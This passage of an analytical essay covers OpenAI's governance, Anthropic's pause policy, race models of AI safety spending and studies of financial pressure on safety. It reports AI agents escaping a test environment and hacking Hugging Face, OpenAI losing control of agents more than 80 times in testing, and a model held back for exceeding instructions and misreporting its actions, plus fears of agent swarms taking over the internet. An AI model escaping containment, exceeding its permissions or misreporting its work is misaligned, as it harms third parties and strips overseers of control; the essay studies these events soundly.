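| Sunday 19 November | Replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, who had run the streaming service Twitch | |
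| Monday 20 November | | Microsoft said it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new laboratory; nearly all the staff threatened to follow them |
| Tuesday 21 November | Agreed to reinstate Altman under a new board | |

In their letter, the employees demanded that the whole board resign and suggested two new directors. According to Fan and Nguyen, the employees also rejected the argument that OpenAI was moving too fast to consider safety. Sutskever, one of the four directors behind the dismissal, now wanted to reverse it and signed the letter too.

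Microsoft had a licence to use much of OpenAI's technology, so its new laboratory could have built on it. Some investors looked into suing the board, though OpenAI had warned them in writing that its mission came before their profits. Employees were about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt, but it went ahead after he returned.

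Only D'Angelo kept his seat. Bret Taylor, a former chair of Twitter, became chair of the new board, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined it. Altman and Brockman did not get their seats back at first, but Altman rejoined in March 2024. The nonprofit still controlled the company, and Microsoft still had no vote.

### Why the board lost

The simplest explanation is that the board needed the staff. As Tallarita noted, Microsoft could in effect have acquired OpenAI by hiring them. The nonprofit would then have had no say over their work. Refusing to give in would have helped the mission only if the upheaval slowed dangerous work, and the directors had little reason to count on that.

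The directors also prepared badly. They told the public that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples. According to Brockman, Murati was the only other manager who knew of the plan in advance, and the board had no permanent successor ready. Sutskever later testified in Musk's lawsuit that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. He had not expected the staff to feel strongly about the dismissal.

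In 2024, Toner gave some examples, saying that Altman had misinformed the board about OpenAI's safety processes and had not told it that he owned the company's start-up fund. Some employees might have hesitated to sign the letter if they had heard this on the first day. But the directors had a reason for secrecy, since Altman could have rallied staff and investors against them before they voted.

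Fried and Reiter think the directors were wrong to dismiss Altman at all. They argue that the dismissal harmed the mission the directors were guarding because it endangered the whole company, led all but one of the directors who opposed Altman to lose their seats, and ended with many of the most safety-minded researchers leaving to start possible rivals. Sutskever, for example, founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024.

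This criticism is strongest if the directors were trying to protect the public from dangerous AI. Fried and Reiter say only that safety was apparently part of the directors' motive. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, a law firm found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The new board had an interest in calming things down, so its summary may not settle the matter. If the summary is right, the directors did what any board might do with a chief executive it no longer believed. There would still have been a safety problem if they could not trust what they were told about safety, even if no particular product worried them.

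Commercial pressure and poor preparation probably both contributed to the failure of the board's attempt to remove Altman. Once Microsoft had offered everyone a job, the staff had little to lose by leaving, and a better explanation from the board might have come too late. Talking to Microsoft earlier might have prevented the offer, but it could also have given Altman time to prepare.

The board also had few practical ways to act short of dismissing Altman. It could have ordered more testing or delayed a product, but it had no committee with the staff and information to do this routinely. Directors who doubted what he told them therefore had to either tolerate the situation or try to dismiss him and risk destroying the company.

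### How investors priced the nonprofit's control

After Altman's return, OpenAI's investors wanted it to have a more conventional corporate structure. In October 2024, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion on terms that let investors ask for their money back if it did not restructure within two years. In March 2025, it announced a round of up to $40 billion led by SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, which could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year.

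These investors had no votes on the nonprofit's board, but their contracts made it expensive to keep the existing structure. The board, whose members were nearly all new since 2023, let the company accept these terms. It may have thought OpenAI could not compete without the money, but it let investors set a deadline for changing the structure it was supposed to protect.

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed turning the for-profit company into a PBC that the nonprofit would no longer control. The nonprofit would receive shares and spend its wealth on charity. Former employees, charities and Musk objected. In May 2025, after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control. It still intended to create a PBC and abolish the cap on profits.

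State attorneys general supervise charities' assets, so either of them could have asked a court to block the plan. A lawsuit could easily have lasted beyond SoftBank's deadline and cost OpenAI up to $20 billion. The deadline pressured the nonprofit to restructure, but it also gave the attorneys general more power to set conditions.

In October 2025, OpenAI completed the recapitalisation, which changed who owned the company. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26%, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) valued the Foundation's share at $130 billion, which implies the whole company was worth $500 billion. The Foundation also received the right to more shares if the share price rose more than tenfold over 15 years.

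In exchange, the nonprofit lost its claim on profits above the cap. The early investor whose $10 million stake earned $3 billion could now keep all of it. The board also lost some of its power to decide when OpenAI had built AGI, a decision that affected Microsoft's rights to the technology. Under a new agreement with Microsoft, a panel of independent experts would have to confirm any announcement that OpenAI had built AGI.

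SoftBank completed its investment in December 2025, although the nonprofit still controlled the board. Investors apparently cared more about the profit cap than about who appointed the directors. They may have trusted the Foundation to use its powers sensibly, or concluded from the events of 2023 that it would not dare use them.

### The attorneys general's conditions

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had investigated OpenAI's plans for a year and a half, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). The formal notices of the final deal came on 10 and 13 October 2025, and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is dated 27 October. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a Statement of No Objection. Not For Private Gain (2026) counts 20 concessions in the two documents. The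 main ones for safety follow.

| Subject | Condition |
| --- | --- |
| Safety and security decisions | The company's directors may consider only the mission |
| Safety and Security Committee | This committee of the nonprofit can require safeguards and can halt a release |
| Control of the board | The Foundation appoints and removes the company's directors |
| Changes to the Foundation's powers | The attorneys general must have 21 days' notice before any restriction takes effect |
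| Regular meetings | The Foundation's directors meet the attorneys general's staff twice a year, and senior company managers meet them every quarter |

Not For Private Gain considers the rule about safety decisions the most important of the 20. Suppose a three-month delay would make a serious accident less likely but cost shareholders $5 billion. The directors of an ordinary PBC would have to weigh that loss against the public benefit, but OpenAI's directors must ignore it and consider only whether the delay would help AGI benefit humanity.

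Money could still influence a director's vote. She might believe that OpenAI is more responsible than its rivals and that losing $5 billion would let one of them overtake it. She could then vote against the delay for the sake of the mission. According to The Decoder (2026), OpenAI's lawyers made a similar argument in court in 2026, saying that the company had needed to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind. The argument may be sincere, and sometimes right, but it would let directors justify many of the decisions that shareholders want.

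The Safety and Security Committee is a more practical tool. OpenAI created it in May 2024 with Altman as a member, and he left that September when the company made it independent of management. Its chair, Zico Kolter, is a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Under California's conditions, he sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's.

The committee can make much smaller demands than replacing the chief executive, such as requiring another test or a six-week delay. Employees who would threaten to leave over Altman's dismissal are unlikely to do so over six weeks of testing. Investors would also find it harder to organise against a short delay, especially if the committee could show them worrying test results.

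The committee has explicit power to halt releases, but a model can do harm before it is released. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The committee's power to require safeguards might let it restrict such a test, but only if someone tells it about the danger in time.

The Foundation's independence is also in doubt, because in October 2025 nearly all its directors also sat on the company's board. The overlap helps them understand the business, but a director who has approved a product launch at the company may be reluctant to question it at the Foundation. CalMatters asked OpenAI how it would protect the Foundation's independence and got no reply. Not For Private Gain judged the resulting structure a substantial improvement on the original proposal, but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission.

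### Musk's lawsuit

Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's transformation went to trial in the spring of 2026. He accused Altman and Brockman of using his donations to build a for-profit business worth $800 billion, according to the Daily Journal. His lawyer, Steven Molo, compared the for-profit company to a museum gift shop that takes over the museum and sells the Picassos. OpenAI's lawyers answered that Musk had attached no conditions to his donations.

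On 18 May, after about two hours of discussion, the nine-member jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it did not decide who was right. The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed his claims. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding, Fortune (2026) reports.

Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal. He filed the federal case in August 2024, so the three-year limit reached back to August 2021. By then, OpenAI had operated a for-profit subsidiary for two years, and Microsoft had invested $1 billion. But the nonprofit still fully controlled the company, and OpenAI did not propose ending that control until December 2024.

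It is hard for donors to challenge a nonprofit that changes in stages. A donor who had sued OpenAI in 2019 would have struggled to show what the charity had lost, and one who waited until the change was obvious risked missing the deadline to sue.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* predicts that the appeal will be decided on a narrow question, such as when a reasonable person would have noticed the change. It also concludes that the case shows how hard it is to rely on private individuals to enforce a nonprofit's rules. Even if Musk won on the time limit, another hearing would have to decide whether OpenAI broke its promises.

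### California's second intervention

The two attorneys general have more power than donors to enforce the 2025 conditions, and both reserved the right to go to court. Some campaigners wanted them to act before OpenAI sold shares to the public. The Economic Security Project reports that a coalition asked Bonta to commission an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets. The coalition also wanted him to check whether the Foundation was honouring its commitments and was sufficiently protected from conflicts of interest.

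California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation as a defendant alongside the company. He brought the case under state laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance, which apply equally to companies without a nonprofit parent.

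In October 2025, Bonta said his concessions would ensure that "safety will be prioritized". He has since blamed the attack on a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

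No court has tested these allegations. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that Bonta was singling out the company over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The spokesperson also said OpenAI had published detailed reports on the attack and strengthened its safeguards.

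If Bonta's account is correct, the Foundation's powers would have been of little use in July. He writes that OpenAI claims to have discovered the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. A committee that depends on managers for information could not have stopped an attack the managers had not noticed. The committee might have asked beforehand how well OpenAI was monitoring its agents, particularly since Bonta says the company missed or ignored earlier signs that they were escaping.

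He also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it has given him little beyond public information in response to his subpoenas. Regular meetings with managers evidently did not give him all the information he wanted.

### The delayed stock market listing

OpenAI has also postponed its stock market listing, though probably not because the Foundation demanded it. In June 2026, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reported that Altman was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion. By September, public concern about AI safety had grown, and Altman said the company would not rush, according to *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026).

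Brockman gave a commercial explanation in November, saying that OpenAI would list "when we feel is the right time for us" and that he felt extremely good about the business (Ryan, *OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness*). The company's annualised revenue had risen 70% in one quarter.

Private investors seem to have been less enthusiastic. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported on 1 December that OpenAI had reduced the amount it was seeking from $30 billion to at most $20 billion, and its target valuation from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. If that report is right, the Foundation may soon face the same problem as in 2024, when the company needed money from investors who could ask for changes in return. The attorneys general would now get 21 days' notice of any change that restricted the Foundation's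 powers, but not necessarily of a promise to launch a product by a certain date.

### The committee's part in the 2026 pauses

OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models in September 2026 and a few days later held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its instructions and telling users what it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) says researchers had raised the concerns.

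Neither news report mentions the Foundation or the Safety and Security Committee, so the reports don't show that either body influenced the decisions. The committee could have intervened privately, or managers could have held the model back because they expected the committee to object. But managers at an ordinary company might also have held it back, since customers don't want a model that goes beyond its instructions.

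Paul Christiano, the former Anthropic trustee, had joined the Foundation's board and the committee less than three weeks before OpenAI held back the model. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of irreversibly losing control of AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, though he stressed that these numbers were rough expressions of his beliefs. He thought the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and said developers should slow down if necessary.

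Christiano also wrote that people should judge AI companies by behaviour and results they can verify. It is hard to judge the committee this way if outsiders cannot tell when it has required a safeguard or stopped a release. Publishing a short account of each intervention, without the technical details, would help and would also show whether the committee had ever overruled the managers.

In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, who then wrote to the committee and two other oversight groups. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Tomek Korbak, Wang and Balesni warned that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak openly. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an independent organisation that investigated the attack on Hugging Face. He said OpenAI had told him it dismissed him because of how he communicated with METR.

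OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. The researchers said they had tried to follow the rules as they stood during an unprecedented investigation. Outsiders do not have enough evidence to judge which account is right.

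The letter matters to the committee even if OpenAI was right to dismiss them. In 2023, the directors acted largely because they did not trust what the chief executive told them. Today's committee has more precise powers, but it still needs employees who will tell it when managers have missed or played down a danger. It could make this easier by regularly meeting researchers without their managers and interviewing those who leave.

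## Whether one company can keep spending on safety while rivals do not

The people charged with protecting an AI company's mission might approve a risky release even if they cared only about humanity and nobody could overrule them, because a delay could let a less careful rival take the lead. Their control of the board wouldn't determine which company would be ahead if theirs slowed down.

### A race that rewards cutting corners

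*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team does not mind who wins when e is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

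Suppose n teams are competing, and none knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e, so the cut gains the team εse/μ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely, for an expected loss of ε/n. The gain equals the loss when every team's safety level s is μ/(en), and no team can then do better by changing its own safety. If μ/(en) is more than 1, every team takes full precautions.

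If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1). If all teams know each other's capabilities, the most capable team wins and chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team. Safety cannot exceed 1 in either case. When μ is 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
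| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Enmity between teams always raises the risk, and adding more teams usually does. The risk falls as μ rises, because a team then gains little from skipping precautions compared with what it gains from being good at the work. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability.

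Enmity (e) can come from concern for the mission as well as from greed. A trustee who thinks a rival would build AI recklessly, or hand it to a dictator, also has a high e. In this model, replacing profit-minded directors with mission guardians therefore makes a company more cautious only if the guardians mind losing to that rival less than the directors did. OpenAI's old promise to help a rival that shared its values amounted to setting e near zero for that rival.

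The formula for a visible leader, s = Δ/e, also fits Stavros Gadinis's remark that Anthropic held back its Mythos model when it thought it was ahead. A company with a small lead is much less able to hold back a model.

The model leaves out a lot. Each team chooses its level of safety once, the first AI ends the race, and there are no customers or regulators. Real companies release an AI system, see what their rivals do, and choose again a few months later.

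### When caution pays

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then at OpenAI, described safety as a collective action problem. Every company would be better off if all of them were careful, but each may cut corners because it expects the others to. The paper uses invented numbers to show what one company gains in each situation.

| | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
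| --- | --- | --- |
| Company is careful | 10 | 0 |
| Company is careless | 8 | 4 |

Let p be the chance that the rival is careful. Being careful earns the company 10p on average, and being careless earns it 8p + 4(1 − p). Being careful earns more if p is above two-thirds.

Askell and colleagues list five things that make caution more attractive: more trust (a higher p), a larger gain when both companies are careful, a smaller loss from being careful alone, a smaller gain from exploiting a careful rival, and a larger loss when both are careless. A fine of 3 for any careless company would change the payoffs in the bottom row to 5 and 1, and caution would then be the better choice if p were above one-sixth. But if there were no fine and exploiting a careful rival earned 12 instead of 8, caution would be the worse choice however high p was.

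Drug companies also want to be first, yet they don't usually compete by skipping safety tests. Askell and colleagues thought this was probably because regulators, courts and customers make carelessness expensive. They expected these pressures to be weaker in AI, partly because a large disaster could cost more than the company responsible could pay.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked whether two companies that care only about profit would ever slow down voluntarily. In their model, each company chooses from moment to moment how fast to advance its AI, while safety research advances at a fixed, slower rate. Once the more advanced of the two AIs gets ahead of safety research, a disaster could permanently end both companies' profits.

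If the risk that racing causes a disaster is low, the companies race. If it is high, racing is no longer stable and they hold back. In between, either outcome can last, depending on what each company expects of the other. Suppose both companies' profits grow by 20% a year when they race and by 10% when they keep pace with safety research. In the simplest version of the model, they both do better by holding back only if racing carries a disaster risk of more than about 10% a year. Paul Christiano's rough estimate of a 4% chance of losing control of AI over the next year is below that threshold.

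That calculation counts only lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint becomes easier to sustain if companies also count some of the harm to society. Mission guardians exist to make companies count that harm, so corporate structure can matter even in a race, especially if both companies have mission guardians.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic, concluding that companies race however large the catastrophe would be, if the winner gains enough and everyone shares the catastrophe. The pressure to race therefore depends largely on whether a company that falls behind can recover. Askell and colleagues point out that companies entering a market late often do well, because they can learn from the leader's research and mistakes.

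These models also give different results on openness. Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes a race more dangerous, whereas Fudenberg and Koh found that secrecy makes restraint harder, because a company can build up a lead before its rival notices and responds. The results differ because teams in the first model choose only once, so they can use information about rivals only to decide how much safety to give up, while companies in the second keep choosing and can respond to a rival's restraint with their own. AI companies also keep choosing, so Fudenberg and Koh's result is probably the better guide.

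### What it costs to spend more than a rival

A company can also lose ground gradually, even when there is no single winner. Suppose two companies each start with a budget of 100. The careful one spends 20% on safety and the other spends 5%, and both spend the rest on making their AI more capable. In each later round, they split a total budget of 200 in proportion to what each spent on capability in the previous round. The careful company's second budget is therefore 80/175 of 200, or about 91.4.

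| Rounds completed | Careful company's budget | Rival's budget | Careful company's safety spending | Safety spending by both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 20 | 25 |
| 1 | 91.4 | 108.6 | 18.3 | 23.7 |
| 3 | 74.8 | 125.2 | 15.0 | 21.2 |
| 5 | 59.5 | 140.5 | 11.9 | 18.9 |

After five rounds, the careful company has 30% of the market. It still spends the promised fifth of its budget on safety, but that fifth now buys 40% less. Total safety spending has also fallen by about a quarter, because business has moved to the company that spends less on safety. A board that foresaw this might cut safety spending to stop the decline, even if every director cared only about the mission.

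Customers could prevent this by paying for safety. In the first round, the careful company spends 80 on capability and its rival spends 95. The careful company therefore keeps half the market if each dollar it spends on capability brings in about 19% more business than each dollar its rival spends (95/80 = 1.19).

Some safety work also improves the product. If half of each company's safety spending improved its product as much as capability spending does, the careful company would end up with 40% of the market, and a premium of about 8% would be enough to keep its share at half.

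The fixed total of 200 is the least realistic part of the example. If the market grew by half in each round, the careful company's share would still fall to 30%, but its budget would reach 452 and its safety spending would rise from 20 to 90. It would have less influence over the industry but far more money for research. Companies can also raise money from investors, as Anthropic did in its listing, and a company that falls behind can copy some of the leader's work cheaply. A serious accident could drive customers away from the careless company, or lead to rules that hurt both.

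Customers buy safety and capability together, so it is hard to tell how large a premium safety earns. Recent sales suggest that capability matters a great deal. Anthropic's revenue rose 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which thezvi calls disappointing for the company. He attributes this partly to customers disliking several Claude models while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. If he is right, safety did not keep those customers loyal for even a few months. But few businesses grow by 45% in a quarter while losing market share, so Anthropic was hardly short of money for safety research.

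### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic publishes a frontier safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets the safeguards it must have in place based on what its models can do. For more than two years, the policy included a promise to pause if safeguards fell behind. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that promise. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

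Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do useful safety research. It also said that some safeguards it had planned for very capable models were hard for one company to achieve alone. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told TIME that he saw little sense in making such promises alone while competitors were moving fast. Anthropic's new policy separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic also promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models.

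The new condition closely resembles the leader's formula in the race model because both make caution depend on the size of the lead. The new policy lets the company carry on in a close race, when the old promise would have mattered most. Anthropic also judges for itself whether it is far enough ahead. Chris Painter of METR worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm.

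A promise to stop regardless of what rivals do means little if nobody expects the company to keep it, and a narrower promise may be more honest. But Anthropic was able to abandon its earlier promise by rewriting its own policy, so outsiders have reason to wonder how long the narrower one will last. Anthropic also made the change before the trust's appointees had a majority on the board.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that the industry had to slow down. AI had begun to help build its successors (recursive self-improvement), and he thought this was speeding up progress dangerously. The attack on Hugging Face also made him fear that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of AI agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

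Amodei saw little point in slowing down in 2023, when researchers could not learn much about the dangers of later models from the weak ones they had. He now thought that an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, democratic countries and their companies would coordinate, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to only the first step on its own. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would let companies do the safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which explains why he wanted others to join in the remaining steps.

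Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing took a similar position on acting alone. In thezvi's reading, it also made recursive self-improvement ("closing the loop") central to the business and warned that Anthropic would lose to its rivals without it. That is hard to reconcile with Amodei's September essay, which said companies should pursue recursive self-improvement "very carefully, if at all".

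Anthropic then did more on its own than the filing had suggested it would. Eleven days after its shares began trading, it announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks (Ortutay, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Amodei called the delay "very substantial" given that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

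Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using a newly trained model that advances the frontier to help develop later ones, except for safety work. Amodei wants a law that would make every company wait 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long. The gap suggests how much competition limits what Anthropic will do alone. But the 14-day wait may be shorter partly because it is an experiment, as Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* describes it.

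METR found in a November assessment that Anthropic's AI capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before, and that Anthropic's use of AI in its own research probably caused most of the acceleration, NPR reports. A six-week delay offsets little of that acceleration.

### Whether a careful leader raises everyone's standards

Amodei responds to the race models by arguing that a successful, careful company changes what its rivals do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over. After a few such conversations, he writes, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He thinks customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. In the worked example, the rival would respond by raising its safety spending from 5% towards 20%.

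There is some evidence that Anthropic's safety commitments lead rivals to make similar ones. Anthropic published its first frontier safety policy in September 2023. OpenAI published one three months later, and Google DeepMind published its own in May 2024. Sam Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators soon after Amodei made it, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. The companies may have had other reasons, such as pressure from governments after the attack on Hugging Face, but the timing fits Amodei's account.

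Rivals have been quicker to copy policies and evaluator access than delays. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's September essay but thought research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

Companies can also copy each other's exceptions to safety rules. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it might relax its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's change in February 2026 followed similar reasoning. If each company's safety standards depend on what its rivals do, one careless company can lead all of them to relax their standards.

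Amodei admits that a leading company has more influence on its rivals but also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Anthropic's approach encourages rivals to race towards more powerful AI as well as towards better safety practices. He considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate, so he thinks an industry that met them would still be unsafe. He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company can influence its rivals from second place, which weakens the case for staying in front.

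Both men could be right about the direction of the effect. Anthropic may have improved its rivals' safety practices and also brought dangerous models closer. Nobody can observe an industry without Anthropic for comparison.

### Rules that bind rivals together

Rivals don't reliably copy costly restraint, so Amodei and others want measures that would apply to every company. Embedded evaluators would mainly help companies trust one another. Six METR researchers have had employee-like access to new Claude models since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. If evaluators at several companies could confirm that each company was keeping its promises, none would have to guess whether it was being careful alone. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, the evaluators would also shorten the time in which a company could build a hidden lead.

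Thezvi says the companies have so far given evaluators less access than they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Access alone also does not slow the companies down. METR could report that Anthropic was accelerating but had no power to stop it.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Askell and colleagues note that American nuclear operators' system of inspecting one another has a better reputation than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, perhaps because a government regulator backs the nuclear scheme and can impose penalties. The accord looks more like the chemical industry's programme.

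Existing laws are binding, but they require less than Amodei proposes. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027. Companies largely set their own standards under such laws, so a careless company can comply by promising little. Thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote a framework for SB 53 separate from its own safety policy, which he sees as a sign that companies will write one document to comply with the law and use another in practice. The penalties are also small for companies of this size. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic took in about every eight minutes in the third quarter.

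The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks as well as disclose them. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue. For Anthropic, whose revenue over the year to September was about $35 billion, the maximum would be roughly $1 billion. The law still leaves companies considerable room to decide how much testing is enough, and it does not limit how fast they may advance.

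Amodei's proposed law would require risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators and the 60- to 90-day wait. It would also block the training or release of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. This would directly limit the speed of AI development, which neither the accord nor the existing state laws do.

Some critics think even this is too weak. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wants to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, has the opposite worry. He says the plan depends on trustworthy regulators, and that rules only rich companies can afford to follow would let those companies shut out newcomers. Such rules could still be a good idea, but Anthropic would profit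 from them, so its support is weaker evidence that it will make sacrifices for safety than a delay at its own expense would be.

A shared minimum could help a careful company even if it were well below what that company already spends. In the worked example, if a law made the rival spend 15% on safety while the careful company stayed at 20%, the careful company would have 42% of the market after five rounds instead of 30%. A premium of about 6% would be enough to keep it at half the market. The two companies' combined safety spending would be 34 instead of 19. The careful company's guardians would also find it much easier to defend a spending gap of five percentage points than one of fifteen.

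The companies cannot simply agree on such a minimum among themselves, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Amodei acknowledges that some kinds of coordination would need government support. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Trump has rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". China's state-run Global Times described Amodei's September proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. According to Punto Informatico, a federal law may become more likely when Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but Trump could still veto it.

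## How financial pressure has affected safety in other industries

The models of competition use invented numbers, but researchers have measured the effects of financial pressure in industries with accident records. Studies of airlines, factories and nursing homes have mostly found that pressure makes accidents, injuries or deaths more common, often by between 5% and 12%. There are exceptions, and some companies became safer after leaving the stock market.

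### Airline profits and accidents

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and asked whether an airline that earned less in one year had more accidents the next. She controlled for flight length, the airline's experience, where it flew, and the general improvement in safety over the period.

She measured profit by operating margin, the share of sales left after running costs but before interest and tax. When an airline's margin was 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation), its accident rate was 7.4% lower. For a typical airline in the early 1980s, that meant 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

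Good managers might both make money and prevent accidents, so profitable airlines could have fewer accidents even if financial pressure had no effect on safety. Rose therefore compared each airline with its own record in other years, and the link between higher profits and fewer accidents became stronger.

Her main estimate is still uncertain because accidents were rare. The average airline had 1.3 a year, and a fatal one about every six years. The link also came mostly from smaller airlines, and she found no clear effect among the largest. She suggested this may be because regulators watch large airlines more closely, or because large airlines can raise money more easily in a bad year.

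Peter Madsen's later study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 found a different pattern. Airlines were safest when their profits were either far above or far below their target, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*. One explanation is that a small saving matters most to an airline that has nearly reached its target. If so, the companies most tempted to cut corners may be ones that are doing reasonably well.

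### Debt, cash and workplace injuries

*Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) matched government injury records with the accounts of 2,251 American companies from 2002 to 2009. When a company's debt rose by about 22% of its assets (one standard deviation), injuries at its workplaces were 5.6% higher the following year. Past debt predicted injuries but future debt did not, which makes it less likely that the injuries caused the debt.

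The results for cash were less consistent. Companies with more cash had fewer injuries, but the link disappeared when Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself over time. They then looked at three events that changed some companies' cash flow for reasons unrelated to safety. The table gives the estimated effect of a change in yearly cash flow equal to about 15% of a company's assets.

| Event | Companies affected | Estimated effect on injuries | Main doubt |
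| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tax holiday on foreign profits, 2004 | Those with profits abroad gained cash | 8.7% fewer | Less certain when compared only within the same industry |
| Credit crisis, 2007–08 | Those with large debts falling due lost cash | 11.9% more | Injuries were already following different trends in the two groups |
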